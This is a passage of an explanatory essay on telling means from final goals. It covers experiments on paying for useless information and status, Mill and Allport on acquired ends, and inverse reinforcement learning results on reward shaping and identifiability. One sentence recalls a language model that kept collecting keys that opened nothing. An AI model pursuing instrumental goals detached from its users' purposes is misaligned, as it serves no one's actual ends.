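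Information can also be worth nothing even when it arrives in time. Suppose the chance that the prize is behind the left door is either 100 per cent or 60 per cent, with each equally likely, and someone offers to reveal which. The left door is the better choice in both cases. A person who chooses it will win 80 per cent of the time on average, with or without the information, and so should pay nothing for it.

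### Paying to feel sure

Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, asked students at New York University to choose between two boxes, one of which held $20. A computer picked one of two urns at random, drew a ball from it, and put the money in the box marked on the ball. In one version, all 100 balls in the first urn were marked A, as were 60 of the 100 in the second. The students knew this and could pay 50 cents to learn which urn the computer had used. Box A was the better choice either way, but 18 of 23 students paid.

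Participants paid less often when the price was higher. In a version where the second urn had 51 A balls, 74 per cent paid when the price was 50 cents, 57 per cent when it was $2, and 26 per cent when it was $4, a fifth of the prize.

Some of them may not have realised that the information was useless. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir had earlier found that most students would give up a discount on a holiday to wait for an exam result, although most would have gone whether they passed or failed. To test for this mistake, Eliaz and Schotter asked a second group which box they would choose for each urn, and only then offered them the information. A third group could buy the information only after choosing a box.

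| When the students could buy the information | Number who paid 50 cents |
|---|---|
| Before choosing a box | 18 of 23 |
| Before choosing, but after saying what they would do for each urn | 11 of 21 |
| After choosing a box | 1 of 21 |

The last row is evidence against the idea that the students wanted the information for its own sake, since the same fact was on sale for the same price. Eliaz and Schotter conclude that people like to feel confident at the moment they decide. In their model, a person who expects to win with probability θ gets satisfaction θ + v(θ), where v measures the pleasure of confidence and rises faster as θ approaches 1.

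If v(θ) = θ², for example, a student who doesn't know the urn has a θ of 0.8 and a satisfaction of 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. A student who finds out has a satisfaction of 2 half the time and 0.96 the other half, which averages 1.48. The second student is slightly better off on average, though both have the same chance of winning. One participant wrote afterwards, "what I bought was a sense of security".

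So the information was still a means to feeling sure, even though the experiment had made it useless for winning money. This can happen in any such test, because experimenters can remove only the uses they have thought of.

### Waiting for a result

The confidence explanation applies only when people have a decision to be confident about. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) removed that decision in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*. Participants played lotteries with an even chance of winning 20 cents and waited while five cards turned over one at a time. They could choose between two sets of cards, but their choice did not affect the lottery. In one set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards meant a loss. The other set gave no information about the result.

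The meaningful cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which participants paid only if they won. When the cards were free, people chose them much more than half the time, and some still chose them at every price. The 40 people in the first experiment gave up an average of 2.9 per cent of their available winnings, and another 40 in the second gave up about the same. These sums are small, but anyone who wanted only money would have given up nothing.

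These people paid for information when they had nothing to decide, but Eliaz and Schotter's third group didn't. One difference is that the lottery players usually waited 18 seconds for their result, whereas the students learned theirs right after choosing a box, so the information would have spared them hardly any suspense. In a follow-up, Eliaz and Schotter found that more people paid when the result came later, though the increase was too small to rule out chance.

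Bennett and colleagues explain their results with a model in which uncertainty is unpleasant for as long as it lasts. This model fitted the choices of 37 of the 40 people in the first experiment better than a model in which information has only instrumental value. But they point out that a liking for information would predict the same choices as a dislike of uncertainty. Observing more lottery choices would not remove this aliasing. They suggest looking at brain activity, because the brain processes pleasant and unpleasant things in different circuits.

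Monkeys also want information they cannot use. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, trained two macaques to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A few seconds later the monkey received a large or a small drink of water, with equal probability whichever target it chose. One colour brought up a symbol that showed the size of the drink in advance, and the other brought up a symbol that gave no information about it. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time, and the other almost always.

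In a second task, the monkeys still preferred to know the size of the drink early, even though a later symbol always showed it well before the water arrived. They had time to prepare whichever colour they chose, which makes it less likely that they wanted to know early just to get more out of the water, for instance by tensing their cheeks to swish it around. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two colours, the monkeys switched their choices. The brain cells that responded to the prospect of water also responded to the prospect of information.

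The monkeys gave up no water for this, so their choices show a preference but not its strength. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (2016) reports that birds will give up some of their reward to know early. It also proposes a rival explanation, that early good news gives an animal longer to look forward to the reward. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* (2018) measured people's brain signals and found results consistent with both this explanation and the idea that resolving uncertainty is a reward in itself.

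Letting people see only part of a result can separate the desire to reduce uncertainty from the desire for something to look forward to. In one experiment, people received the sum of two random prizes and could look at one of them early for free. The first desire should have led them to look at the prize that varied more, and the second at the prize that was likely to be larger. Of 257 people, 17 per cent seemed to care only about the uncertainty, 18 per cent only about the size, and about half seemed to care about both.

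Even when people seek information with no practical use, we can't be sure that they want to know things. *The Curious U* (2025), a review of theories of curiosity, notes that some motives for seeking such information can compete with learning as much as possible. For example, people who look at the larger prize because it is pleasant to think about learn less than they would have from the other prize.

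### Refusing information that would help

Some people refuse free information even when they are deciding alone and could ignore what they learn. Someone who cared about information only as a means would have no reason to refuse it.

Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited illness that usually begins in middle age. The child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test can show whether they did. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey studied people at risk in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), and found that few took the test before they had symptoms. Untested people made decisions such as when to retire much as if they didn't have the disease, while people who knew they had it decided quite differently. The test would therefore have been useful to some of the untested people, because it would have changed what they did.

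Those who refuse presumably dread the answer. In De Font-Reaulx's sum, knowing would then have negative value in itself, large enough to outweigh the value of its effects. Some may also have a practical reason, such as fear that an insurer will find out.

The refusal, like Ruth's refusal of overtime, reveals more than an acceptance would. It gives an observer good reason to think the person cares a great deal about how the coming years will feel, but not what the person would do with them.

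*People adaptively use information to improve their internal states and external outcomes* (2022) treats these motives as separate. The researchers asked people who could buy information how they expected to feel when they saw it and how uncertain they were, and also considered whether those people could act on it. Someone who saw only the purchase would have to guess all three.

### Rank that matters only for what it brings

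Economists have shown that people can compete for rank without valuing it for its own sake. In *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth* (1992), Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite describe a society whose members want only things to consume and a good marriage partner. If richer people find better partners, people save more than they otherwise would in order to be richer than their rivals. An onlooker would see them competing for position, though none of them would value position if it didn't affect whom they married.

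The same model allows a society in which people inherit their rank and can't improve it with money. People there save less, although they want the same things. On this account, how hard people pursue standing depends on what it gets them in their society.

High status generally brings many benefits. *Human Status Criteria* lists food, territory, mates, powerful allies and health care among them. Wealth can also bring status, as it does in Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite's model, so it may be hard to tell whether a person is pursuing wealth or status.

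Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) argue in *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* that the desire for status is fundamental. They define status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference from others, and distinguish it from power, wealth and a sense of belonging. After reviewing research from several fields, they conclude that people's well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on how much status others give them.

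This is weaker evidence of a final goal than it may seem. If status brings allies and care, people who have it will be healthier and happier even if they want it only for those benefits. A motive can also be fundamental, in the sense that nearly everyone has it, and still be instrumental, as the desire for money is. Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, suggest that the desire for status may help explain why hierarchies persist despite causing much social harm. But people in Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite's model would also keep competing for rank, so the persistence of hierarchies can't show whether people want status for itself or for what it brings. It would help to see what people do when rank brings nothing else.

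### Paying for applause

Huberman, Loch and Önçüler, in *Status as a Valued Resource*, tried this with students at the University of Pennsylvania. Students in groups of four each received 30 cards. In the first round, each sent some to the experimenter, who drew one card from all those the group had sent. The card's owner won the round and went on to a second, where their chance of winning $20 was the number of cards they had kept, divided by 30. Sending more cards raised a student's chance of winning the first round but lowered their chance of winning the money in the second.

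Of the 80 students, 44 played only for the money. The other 36 knew from the start that the experimenter would announce who won the first round, and that the rest of the group would be encouraged to congratulate the winner.

| Average number of cards sent | No announcement | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 16.7 | 19.7 |
| Women | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Everyone | 16.1 | 17.7 |

If the other three players each send 16 cards, a player who wants only the money does best to send about 13. So the students were already sending too many cards without the prospect of applause, either because they misjudged the odds or because they liked to win. The prospect of applause made them send still more, which lowered their expected winnings. If everyone in a group sent the average number, each could expect to win about $2.32 without applause and $2.05 with it.

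The whole increase came from the men. Huberman and colleagues couldn't tell whether women cared less about status in general or only about this kind of status. One of the four women who won the first round in front of their group said she had been a bit embarrassed. A later version of *Status as a Valued Resource*, published in 2004, reports the experiment in five national cultures. People in all five gave up some money for status, but how strongly they pursued it varied.

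The design doesn't remove every use of applause. The players parted after the game, but students at the same university may well meet again. Asking a group to congratulate the winner may also have suggested to some players that they were supposed to try to win the first round.

Leonardo Bursztyn, Bruno Ferman and colleagues ran a field experiment for *Status Goods* (2018) with an Indonesian bank that sold platinum credit cards to high-income customers. The bank offered some customers the platinum card, and others an upgrade with the same benefits but without the platinum label. More customers accepted the platinum card, and they were more likely to use it in social settings. Since the benefits were the same, the extra demand was for the card's prestige.

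But prestige can itself be useful. A waiter or a client may treat the owner of a platinum card better, and the comparison doesn't rule out this motive. The same researchers also found some evidence that raising people's self-esteem made them less interested in such goods. If that is right, people may want the card partly to feel good about themselves, just as they wanted the information about the urns to feel sure.

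A stricter test would look at cases where prestige does harm. *On the value of modesty* (2022) argues that showing off status is a poor strategy when people need others to cooperate with them, and that modesty works better. In those situations, people who want admiration only for what it brings should avoid showing off a platinum card, for example. Those who show it off anyway probably want the admiration itself, unless they haven't noticed the harm.

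### Habits from outside the laboratory

The main objection to these experiments is that participants may be acting from habit, as people do when they press a light switch during a power cut. Outside the laboratory, it usually helps to know things early, and people tend to treat winners well. Someone with a lifetime's experience of this may keep paying for early information or a win where neither helps, without valuing either for its own sake. The language model described earlier similarly kept collecting keys that opened nothing.

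The objection matters because people who pay out of habit lower the likelihood ratio. Suppose 78 per cent of people who want information for its own sake would pay for the useless fact about the urns. If only 5 per cent of everyone else would pay, by mistake, then paying raises the odds that a person wants information for its own sake by a factor of about 16. If habit would make 60 per cent of everyone else pay, paying raises those odds by a factor of only 1.3, little more than one Saturday of Ruth's overtime does.

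Some of the evidence looks like habit. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (2024), people paid on average 1.06 cents for information about uncertain outcomes, but also 0.72 cents when the outcome was already certain. They can't have paid the 0.72 cents to reduce uncertainty, so only the difference, about a third of a cent, clearly depended on there being something to find out.

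Eliaz and Schotter's results are also consistent with habit. In ordinary life, finding out what you can before you choose is a good rule, and finding out afterwards matters much less. People who followed this rule without thinking would pay for information before choosing a box but not after. Some of them would also stop paying once they had to think about each urn, which fits the fall in the share who paid from 78 to 52 per cent.

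One reply is that a habit should fade when it brings no benefit. Eliaz and Schotter gave 24 more students the same choice 20 times. Half of them never bought the information. The others bought it 40 times in the first five rounds and 34 times in the last five, a decline that chance could easily produce. Bennett and colleagues also found no significant change over the seven blocks of their first experiment. But an hour in a laboratory may be too short, and a loss of a few cents too small, to break a habit.

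A better reply comes from the students who had to say what they would do for each urn. In the version with 100 and 60 A balls, all 11 who paid had just said that they would choose box A in either case. They had worked out that the answer wouldn't change their choice, but they still wanted it. The driver in the chocolate example, by contrast, stopped wanting the car keys after learning they were no use. Someone who still wants the answer after learning that it won't help them get the money doesn't want it merely as a means to the money, though they may still want it as a means to feeling confident.

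Bennett and colleagues suggest that valuing information for itself may be useful in natural surroundings, where it is often impossible to calculate what a fact will be worth. A person who values information this way would explore more and sometimes find something valuable. Even if this liking exists because information is generally useful, the person may want to know a particular thing with no use in mind, and by the definition used here, that want would be a final goal.

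Recent research on curiosity is compatible with this. In *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026), the effort people expected an answer to take did not affect how curious they were. Many recent theories instead connect curiosity to how much a person expects to learn. Someone whose curiosity worked this way would often gain useful knowledge without having to ask first what it was for.

The evidence about standing is a weaker answer to the objection. The students in the card game each played once, so the experiment can't show whether applause would have lost its appeal after 20 games. The experimenters also didn't first ask them, as Eliaz and Schotter asked their second group, to work out how winning the first round would affect their chances of getting the $20. Some players clearly saw the conflict, since 42 per cent of those who could win applause described it in a questionnaire afterwards.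 But a player who sent 20 cards may still have thought this was a good way to win the money.

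## When people come to want the means for its own sake

A learner that records money as one of Ruth's final goals makes a mistake only if she doesn't want money for its own sake. Some people do seem to want it for its own sake. Nobody is born knowing what money is, so these people must have first wanted it as a means and only later as an end.

### Money as part of happiness

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill held that people ultimately desire nothing but happiness, so he had to explain how they come to want money for its own sake. He writes that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and is worth only what it will buy. But people come to associate it with everything it helps them get, and eventually just having it makes them happy. As evidence, Mill points out that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to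 use it, and can keep growing while the desires for what it could buy fade.

Power and fame give some immediate pleasure, but Mill thinks people want them so intensely mainly because they help people get the other things they want. If he is right, when a means is useful for almost any purpose, a person's pursuit of it is poor evidence of their other ends, and they are unusually likely to come to want it for its own sake. An observer should therefore not start out nearly certain that a person wants money only for what it buys.

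Mill thinks people come to love virtue in the same way, and that life would have few sources of happiness if they couldn't come to want means for their own sake, so he doesn't see this as a defect. He would encourage the love of virtue without limit, but the love of money, power and fame only until it does more harm than good.

Aristotle said in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that wealth can't be the good people are looking for, because it is only useful for getting something else. This doesn't contradict Mill, because Aristotle was writing about what is worth wanting. He knew that people treat money as an end, and in the *Politics* he complained about those who turn every skill into a way of making money.

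In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore accused Mill of confusing what people desire with what is desirable. He also objected that coins can't be part of a feeling of pleasure, and that by calling a means "part of the end" Mill had broken down the distinction between means and ends that his own theory needed. Moore has a point about the wording. Mill may have meant that the pleasure of owning money is part of happiness, but then money would still be a means to that pleasure.

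We can test this reading by offering a miser a choice between real money and a forged bank statement that he would never see through. If he wants only the pleasure of feeling rich, the forgery would satisfy him as well as the money. If he would rather have the money, he wants more than the feeling. Read the Sequences makes a similar point about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. She wants him to live, even though she won't be there to enjoy believing that he did.

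The German sociologist Georg Simmel, in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), explained why people come to want money for its own sake more than they do other tools. A hammer is for driving nails, and its owner notices when there are none left. Because money has no particular use, its owner never runs out of possible uses and has little reason to ask what it is for. Simmel thought the miser enjoys the possibilities money gives him, which he would lose by spending it.

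### Motives that outlive their reasons

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that the same thing happens to most adult motives. Sigmund Freud and William McDougall had traced adult interests to a few instincts that everyone is born with. Allport accepted that a motive may begin in an instinct, but thought it could later continue without it, as a grown tree no longer needs its seed.

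One of his examples is a sailor who goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. Another is a businessman who has been financially secure for years but works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on his plans. A student who takes a subject because it is compulsory or pleases his parents may become absorbed in it for life.

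Allport also cites experiments. Rats that had learned a task when hungry often performed it when full. Rats trained on a long, difficult route kept using it for a time after they had learned a short one. Factory workers who had sped up for a bonus kept up the pace after the bonus ended.

McDougall objected that if a skill could become a motive, the skills people practise most should be the strongest motives, yet nobody walks or gets dressed because they have become good at it. Allport conceded that perfected skills seldom drive anyone. He replied that unfinished ones do, as when a child learning to walk walks for the sake of walking, and that interests such as art and science last because nobody ever finishes them. Allport doesn't say so, but money fits this reply well, since a fortune can always be larger.

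However, Allport's evidence mixes acquired ends with habits. The rats on the long route presumably didn't love it. They resemble a case Mill describes separately, in which people keep doing from habit what they no longer desire. Allport's student, by contrast, is unhappy without his subject. Persistence alone can't distinguish an acquired end from a habit, but whether a person misses something when it is gone can help tell them apart.

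Allport's everyday cases could also be explained in other ways. The sailor may always have enjoyed the sea, with the wages as a bonus, and the businessman may fear being poor again. An observer has to be fairly sure that a motive no longer serves any other purpose before calling it independent, and some purposes, such as participants' feeling of confidence in the urn experiment, are easy to overlook.

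### Working for points

In some experiments people pursue a means that they don't want for itself and that does them no good. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) defines a *medium* as a token, such as points or money, that people receive for their effort and can trade for what they want.

In one experiment described in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, students could work for six minutes to get a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes to get a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose vanilla. A second group had the same choice, except that six minutes earned 60 points and seven minutes earned 100. Any total from 50 to 99 points could be exchanged for vanilla, and 100 points for pistachio. More than half of this group chose pistachio.

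The points could only be exchanged for ice cream, so if the groups were alike, the points changed the choices of at least a quarter of the students. The extra minute seems to have looked worthwhile because the longer task earned about 14 points a minute and the shorter one earned 10. Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage, and they describe two other illusions. Points can make an uncertain reward look certain, for example when they buy lottery tickets. They can also make shrinking returns look steady, for example when each hour earns the same number of points but people value the tenth prize less than the first.

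Another possible explanation is that students took the points as a sign of quality. In shops, a higher price often means a better product, so a student unsure about pistachio might reasonably have guessed that the 100-point flavour was better. This explanation is weaker for familiar flavours. Either way, the students spent their points, so the experiment gives no reason to think they wanted points for their own sake.

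### Earning more than one can eat

In *Overearning* (2013), Christopher Hsee and colleagues tested whether people earn more than they can use. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes the set-up. Participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button to interrupt it with a short noise like wood being sawed. High earners received a chocolate for every 20 presses, and low earners for every 120. In a second phase, participants could eat what they had earned but couldn't take any away.

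The high earners, who got a chocolate for every 20 presses of a button, earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. The low earners, who needed 120 presses per chocolate, earned 2.5. The high earners therefore pressed about 210 times and the low earners about 300. If both groups had aimed to earn 4.3 chocolates, the high earners would have pressed 86 times and the low earners 516. Their actual effort differed much less, which fits the researchers' explanation, *mindless accumulation*, in which people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough.

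Andy Lattal, a psychologist at West Virginia University, rejected this explanation in *Overearning?*, a post on the blog of the consultancy Aubrey Daniels International. He argued that people do more of what rewards them, so something in the task must have been rewarding, and the researchers hadn't found out what. He suggested it might be persistence or accumulation itself. If he is right about accumulation, these participants got what they wanted by collecting chocolates.

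Two further experiments count against this. *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one in which some participants had to stop earning at 12 chocolates. They listened to less noise than participants with no limit and rated themselves happier. In the other, people earned jokes, which all appeared on a screen within three minutes, so anyone who earned too many had no time to read them. The best number to earn was 6.6 on average. Participants earned 11.3, but those who had first thought about how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier.

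Thinking about it would give a person who enjoyed accumulating jokes no obvious reason to stop at seven. The question may also have hinted that the researchers approved of moderation, but that wouldn't explain why people were happier. So most of these participants probably wanted the jokes to read, and lost sight of this while earning them.

But some people may have overearned deliberately. *When enough is not enough* (2020) reports that greedier people overearned more in an experiment with 153 participants. A follow-up survey of 297 people suggested that this was because they thought pursuing wealth was more important, not because they minded the work less. When the researchers repeated the task with the same people, overearning fell but didn't disappear, and the greedier participants still overearned more. The fall suggests that some people had made a mistake and learned from it. The remaining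 overearning could come from a wish to accumulate, or from a mistake that takes longer to unlearn.

Hsee doesn't claim that his results apply directly to real life. His experiments removed many of the reasons people have to keep earning, such as saving for emergencies or heirs, or trying to keep up with other people's incomes. *Keeping Up by Working More* (Obst, 2025) examines the last of these reasons.

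### A miser, a retired executive and a scholar

Someone who keeps pursuing a means such as money may want it only for its use, may want it for itself, or may have lost sight of its use and would give it up on reflection. Their behavior looks the same in all three cases until the means stops being useful or they reconsider why they want it.

Suppose a miser has £300,000 in the bank and lives on porridge. If he saves because he fears needing care he can't afford, a guarantee of free care for life would let him spend more. If he loves having money, he will accept the guarantee and keep saving, knowing he will never spend the money. Or he may save out of a habit he learned when he was poor and never reconsidered. In that case, when his daughter asks what the money is for, he can't think of an answer, and after a few uneasy weeks he starts spending more on food.

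A retired executive sits on the boards of four companies, although her pension covers everything she buys. If she wants the fees for her grandchildren's education, she will resign once she has paid for it. If she wants to be rich for its own sake, as some economists suspect of the very rich, she will stay on, but probably only while she is paid. If she would happily serve unpaid, something other than money keeps her there, perhaps company or influence. Or, like the chocolate earners, she may have kept earning without working out how much she needs. In that case, she will resign when someone asks her for the figure and she finds that she passed it years ago.

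A scholar has read about medieval road tolls every evening for 20 years, at first for a book. If he still wants the facts only for the book, he will stop when he finishes it. If, like Allport's student, he has come to want the information for its own sake, he will keep reading even if nobody will ever publish what he writes. If he gave up on the book long ago but still takes notes, he may stop once he admits that he gave up.

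A person may give something up on reflection even though they wanted it for itself. The scholar might decide that he ought to spend his evenings with his sick brother and stop reading about tolls, just as the man in the penicillin example would let his sister die to save the Earth. But the scholar would miss the reading, while the executive who has lost sight of why she was earning will feel mostly relief when she stops.

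### Imagining a world where money buys nothing

One proposed version of this test is to imagine a world in which money no longer buys anything and ask whether you would still want it. If you wouldn't, you want money only as a means.

The test works well for someone like Ruth, who would see at once that she had no use for banknotes, but less well for the miser. If he pictures himself living in that world for years, he may correctly predict that he would lose interest in money, because nothing would keep up the association that Mill describes. But this shows only how his love of money began. A man may also know that he wouldn't love his wife if they had never met, but that doesn't make her a means to anything.

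The miser should instead ask whether, with his present desires, he wants a fortune that he knows will never buy anything. But such a fortune would also bring no power or prestige, so a miser who wanted money for either would give it up too, and the test wouldn't show which he was after. Removing one use at a time, as with the guarantee of free care, reveals more. Read the Sequences offers hope that people can often trace where their values came from by asking what they would do in imagined situations, but warns that some of these situations mislead and that people probably don't store the whole history of their values.

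### Whether the line is sharp

Some writers on AI doubt that human goals divide neatly into ends and means. In their view, children begin with a few wants and find means to satisfy them, then come to want those means for their own sake and need further means to get them. Similarly, the genes that let plants make chlorophyll are ancient, and so many later genes depend on them that evolution can hardly replace them, but they were never the plant's purpose. On this view, goals differ in how much else depends on them and how hard they are to replace, but none is final in any deeper sense.

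One reply is that people come to want a means for its own sake less often than this view predicts. Many people work at a job for decades without coming to love it, and others love something the first time they try it, before it could have been useful. Another reply is that beliefs still separate wanting something as a means from wanting it for its own sake, as they did for the driver who lost interest in the car keys.

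Another reply is that means do become ends, but that perhaps people shouldn't welcome this. A small charity may hire so many managers that it ends up serving their careers, and its founders would have prevented this if they could. A woman who starts saving for a family at 30 might also want to prevent the change if she could see herself at 70, rich and unable to part with any of her money. Mill would probably agree about her, but would point out that the scholar's love of road tolls began in the same way.

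The distinction between means and final goals is still useful when a person comes to want a means for its own sake only gradually. De Font-Reaulx's sum allows for this, because the value an outcome has in itself can grow from zero while its effects on other things matter as much as before. The miser may want his savings partly because he fears illness and partly for their own sake, in which case he would spend a little more if he were guaranteed free care.

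### What a learner should record

| The person | When the use has gone | What the learner should record |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the means for its use | Stops, and doesn't miss it | No reward for the means, and the purpose it served, if the learner can find out |
| Wants the means for itself | Continues, or would miss it | A reward for the means |
| Has lost sight of its use | Continues until they think about it, then stops with little regret | No reward for the means, but a habit that helps to predict what the person will do |

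If a miser loves money for its own sake, a learner that records a reward for money would not be promoting a means to a final goal, because the record would be true. The learner could still get the size of the reward wrong. If the miser also saves because he fears illness, a reward that explained all of his saving would be too large, and an assistant that relied on it would advise him to keep saving even after he had free medical care for life.

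The executive who has lost sight of why she earns money needs the most care, because her habits predict what she will do better than they show what would help her. An assistant that finds her a fifth board seat may be right that she will take it, but it has made her worse off. It would do better to ask her how much money she needs, though asking repeatedly might talk her out of something she enjoys.

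A correct record of a person's final goals can go out of date. If Ruth starts working overtime for her children and comes to love being rich for its own sake, a learner that recorded her goals correctly when she was 30 will have to add money to them by the time she is 60.

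## How learning systems mistake means for ends

The opposite mistake is promotion, in which a learner records a reward for money when the person wants only what it buys. As in the game with the key and the locked door, a reward for money and a reward for what it buys can explain the same behaviour.

Suppose Owen works for a day, spends all his pay on a holiday the next day, and then starts again. The holiday is worth 10 to him, and work in itself is worth nothing. He values a reward that is a day away at nine tenths of its full worth, so on the morning of a working day his plan is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. A program that watches Owen might instead assign a reward of 4.5 to working and 5 to the holiday, which also makes the plan worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.

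The second record comes from the first by *potential shaping*, which changes a reward r into

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is a person's current situation, s′ is the next one, and γ is the discount, 0.9 for Owen. The *potential*, Φ, can assign any number to each situation. In this example it is 5 when Owen has his pay and 0 when he doesn't. Working takes him from 0 to 5, which adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The holiday takes him from 5 back to 0, which subtracts 5.

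The formula adds a reward when the learner enters a situation and subtracts it when the learner leaves. If Owen keeps his pay in his pocket for a day, the shaped reward for that day is 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, so he can't gain by holding on to it. This is why Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell could prove in 1999 that shaping with this formula never changes which behaviour is best.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) pointed out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a program that infers rewards from behaviour can't distinguish the true reward from a shaped one, and that the shaped one may lead to bad choices when the world changes. Suppose Owen's employer goes bankrupt and stops paying, so he no longer has a reason to work. A program that attached the 4.5 to the act of working still assigns 4.5 to each day he goes in. It values working every day for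 ever at 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45, five times what the holiday plan was worth, and so recommends that he keep working.

The program would have avoided this if it had assigned the 4.5 to getting the money instead of to working. But work had always led to pay in Owen's old job, so both versions fitted everything he did there, and watching him there for longer could not have shown which was right.

### What more watching would not settle

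*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with separately proving the same conclusion in 2002, for people whose choices are partly random and whose surroundings and patience the observer already knows. Under these conditions, two rewards that depend on a person's situation and action produce the same choices only if they differ by a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to a more general setting and adds that behaviour also does not determine the reward for anything that never happens.

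This ambiguity does no harm as long as nothing changes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if a person's choices are partly random and a program models them correctly, it will infer a reward that ranks every possible plan in the same order as the true one. They also proved that this guarantee fails if the person's surroundings change even slightly. Some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour are then as far apart as the paper's measure of distance allows.

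A slight change in a raffle's odds can turn a program's accurate predictions into bad advice. Suppose Owen buys tickets that win half the time. Winning is worth 10 to him and losing is worth 0, so a ticket is worth 5 on average. A program could record −990 for winning and 1,000 for losing, which also averages 5 and so predicts the same purchases. If the organisers raise the chance of winning to 51 per cent, a ticket is worth 5.1 to Owen, but the program values it at −14.9, which implies that he should stop buying.

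This is a worst case, and nobody would believe such a record. Like the counting arguments that Thorstad criticises, the theorem covers every mathematically possible reward, however implausible.

A change in patience can cause trouble even when the recorded values aren't absurd. Suppose Owen could also take a day trip worth 6, without working first. At a discount of 0.9, he prefers to work for the holiday, because that plan is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Then he grows impatient and counts tomorrow's rewards at half their value. The holiday plan is now worth 5, so he would rather take the trip. But a program that recorded 4.5 for work and 5 for the holiday calculates 4.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7 for the plan, which is more than 6, and sends him to work.

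Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one option in every situation. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous", and Owen's days at home show why. An economist might assume that a day at home is always worth 0. If that is true, the assumption rules out the record of 4.5 and 5, under which a day at home with money in his pocket would be worth −0.5. But if Owen slightly enjoys a day at home, at 0.5, the same assumption leads the economist to record exactly 4.5 for work and 5 for the holiday. This estimate fits his behaviour perfectly, but the small mistake about days at home makes work look like something he wants for itself.

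Observing a person in different environments can resolve ambiguity about their final goals that more observation in the same environment can't. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two environments can be enough if they differ sufficiently, though such observations are hard to obtain.

### Why the money can look more like the goal

Behaviour may even seem more strongly directed at a means than at the end it serves. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues some outcome than by assuming that it acts at random. In the paper's example, cheese lies to a mouse's left or right. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that wanders at random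 scores 0.

They then prove a theorem about what they call *pseudo-terminal goals*. If a decision and an outcome are connected only through something in between, the decision looks at least as strongly directed at the thing in between as at the outcome. Suppose Owen's work and his holidays are linked only through his bank balance. Then "Owen wants money" predicts his working days at least as well as "Owen wants holidays" does. He wants the same thing from his bank balance whatever the circumstances, so an observer can't tell whether he wants money as a means or as an end.

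The result fails when circumstances affect both Owen's decision to work and his holiday. Suppose the ferry to his island runs only in some summers, he knows in advance which ones, and he works only in those. "Owen wants money" now wrongly predicts that he will work in the other summers too, so "Owen wants holidays" is the better hypothesis. The ferry schedule links his decision to his holiday by a route that doesn't go through his bank balance, so the theorem's condition doesn't hold. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat their score as a measure of evidence, which depends on what the observer chose to record and on the conditions in which the system acted.

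### Mixing reward with value

Fu and colleagues proposed that the program attach rewards only to situations, not to acts. They proved that, under certain conditions, such a program recovers the true reward up to a constant. But if the program has the wrong model of how people choose, the rewards it attaches to situations can also be badly wrong. Marklund and colleagues study this case.

They define *conflation* precisely. A learned reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value V if

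c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

for some positive number c, some number k and some β above 0 and up to 1. The numbers c and k only rescale and shift the learned reward, which changes no preference between plans. β is the *degree of conflation*. When it is close to 0, the learned reward is almost the true one, and when it is 1, the program has simply recorded value as reward.

The example has three abstract states, and Owen's life fits it with a few changes. He now has to wait for work, and each day he waits there is a 1 in 100 chance that a job comes up. A day's work is unpleasant, with a reward of −1. After it he can either work another day or go on holiday, which is worth 100, and after the holiday he has to wait again. His choices are judged by the average reward per day over the long run, with no discount.

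On average he waits 100 days, works for one and is on holiday for one. His total is 99 over 102 days, or about 0.97 a day, which is the best he can do. The worst he can do is −1 a day, by staying at work forever.

| State | Reward | Value, compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for work | 0 | 0 |
| At work | −1 | 97.1 |
| On holiday | 100 | 99.0 |

Being at work has the lowest reward of the three states, but its value is almost as high as the holiday's, because someone at work is only a day away from the holiday. So mixing even a little value into the reward makes work look attractive.

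Suppose the program's reward is right about waiting and about the holiday, but gives work 5, a twentieth of what the holiday is worth.

| Plan | Average per day, by the program's reward | Average per day, in truth |
|---|---|---|
| Work one day, take the holiday, wait again | 1.03 | 0.97 |
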